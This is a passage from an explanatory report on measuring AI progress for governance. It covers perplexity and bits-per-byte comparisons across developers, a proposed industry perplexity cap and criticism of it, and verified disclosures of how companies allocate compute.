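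Persistence tests would also have to account for the floor on log-perplexity, which exists because no model can predict text perfectly, but whose value is unknown. If the floor were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27 percent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same drop would remove 64 percent. A straight line could therefore show progress slowing near the floor, where Pachocki, in Mint's *Explained*, expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

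#### Comparing developers

Different developers divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

Suppose one developer's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token with tokens averaging 4.0 bytes, and another's has 0.72 with tokens averaging 3.6 bytes. Both come to 0.29 bits per byte, so the models predict the text equally well. Yet the 0.08 gap in log-perplexity is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI itself changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports concern that the published series may not correct for this.

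Scores also depend on the choice of text. A model trained on more code will tend to score better on a codebase without being better at everything else. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because it used the same tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's private test text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supports the initiative but says that comparisons between other developers may need bits per byte and new test sets.

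#### What a perplexity limit would miss

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain perplexity levels until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not specify a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone because so much recent progress came from efficiency.

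The proposal's main weakness is that reasoning before answering greatly improves what a model can do without changing its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

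Other critics doubt the measure or the data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits its test set is small. He still wants every developer to publish its scores, because even scores that can't be compared across companies would show which direction each company is moving in.

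### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes a different series, in which companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research and development, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the computers they can see are doing the reported work, and that the company has no others.

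Lifland argues that a company could use hidden compute to evade almost any agreement to slow AI development. A rule that delays training runs also leaves researchers free to keep improving algorithms. Those gains could build up into what he calls a software overhang and cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. Limiting research compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. This argument relies on the same link between experiments and efficiency as Whitfill and colleagues' model. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

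These reports could provide the most regular series of any measure discussed here, with a value for every period whether or not a company released a model. The analyst would need total compute as well as the shares. If a company's compute grew 4x in a year while the share for research fell from 50 to 40 percent, its research compute would still have grown 3.2x. Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct research compute from tax filings.

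The reports would leave out efficiency and, unless they listed individual runs, the size of the largest run. A company that reclassified a project from capabilities to safety research would create an apparent break in the data even though nothing had changed. Auditors would have to prevent this, and they would find it even harder to rule out hidden compute.

Outsiders might never see the figures. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a one-off run by a single developer and would not show whether growth extended across several companies. The series would also have no past data. If quarterly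 reports began in January 2027, there would be only 20 by the end of 2031, still too few to tell a random walk from surprises that fade slowly.
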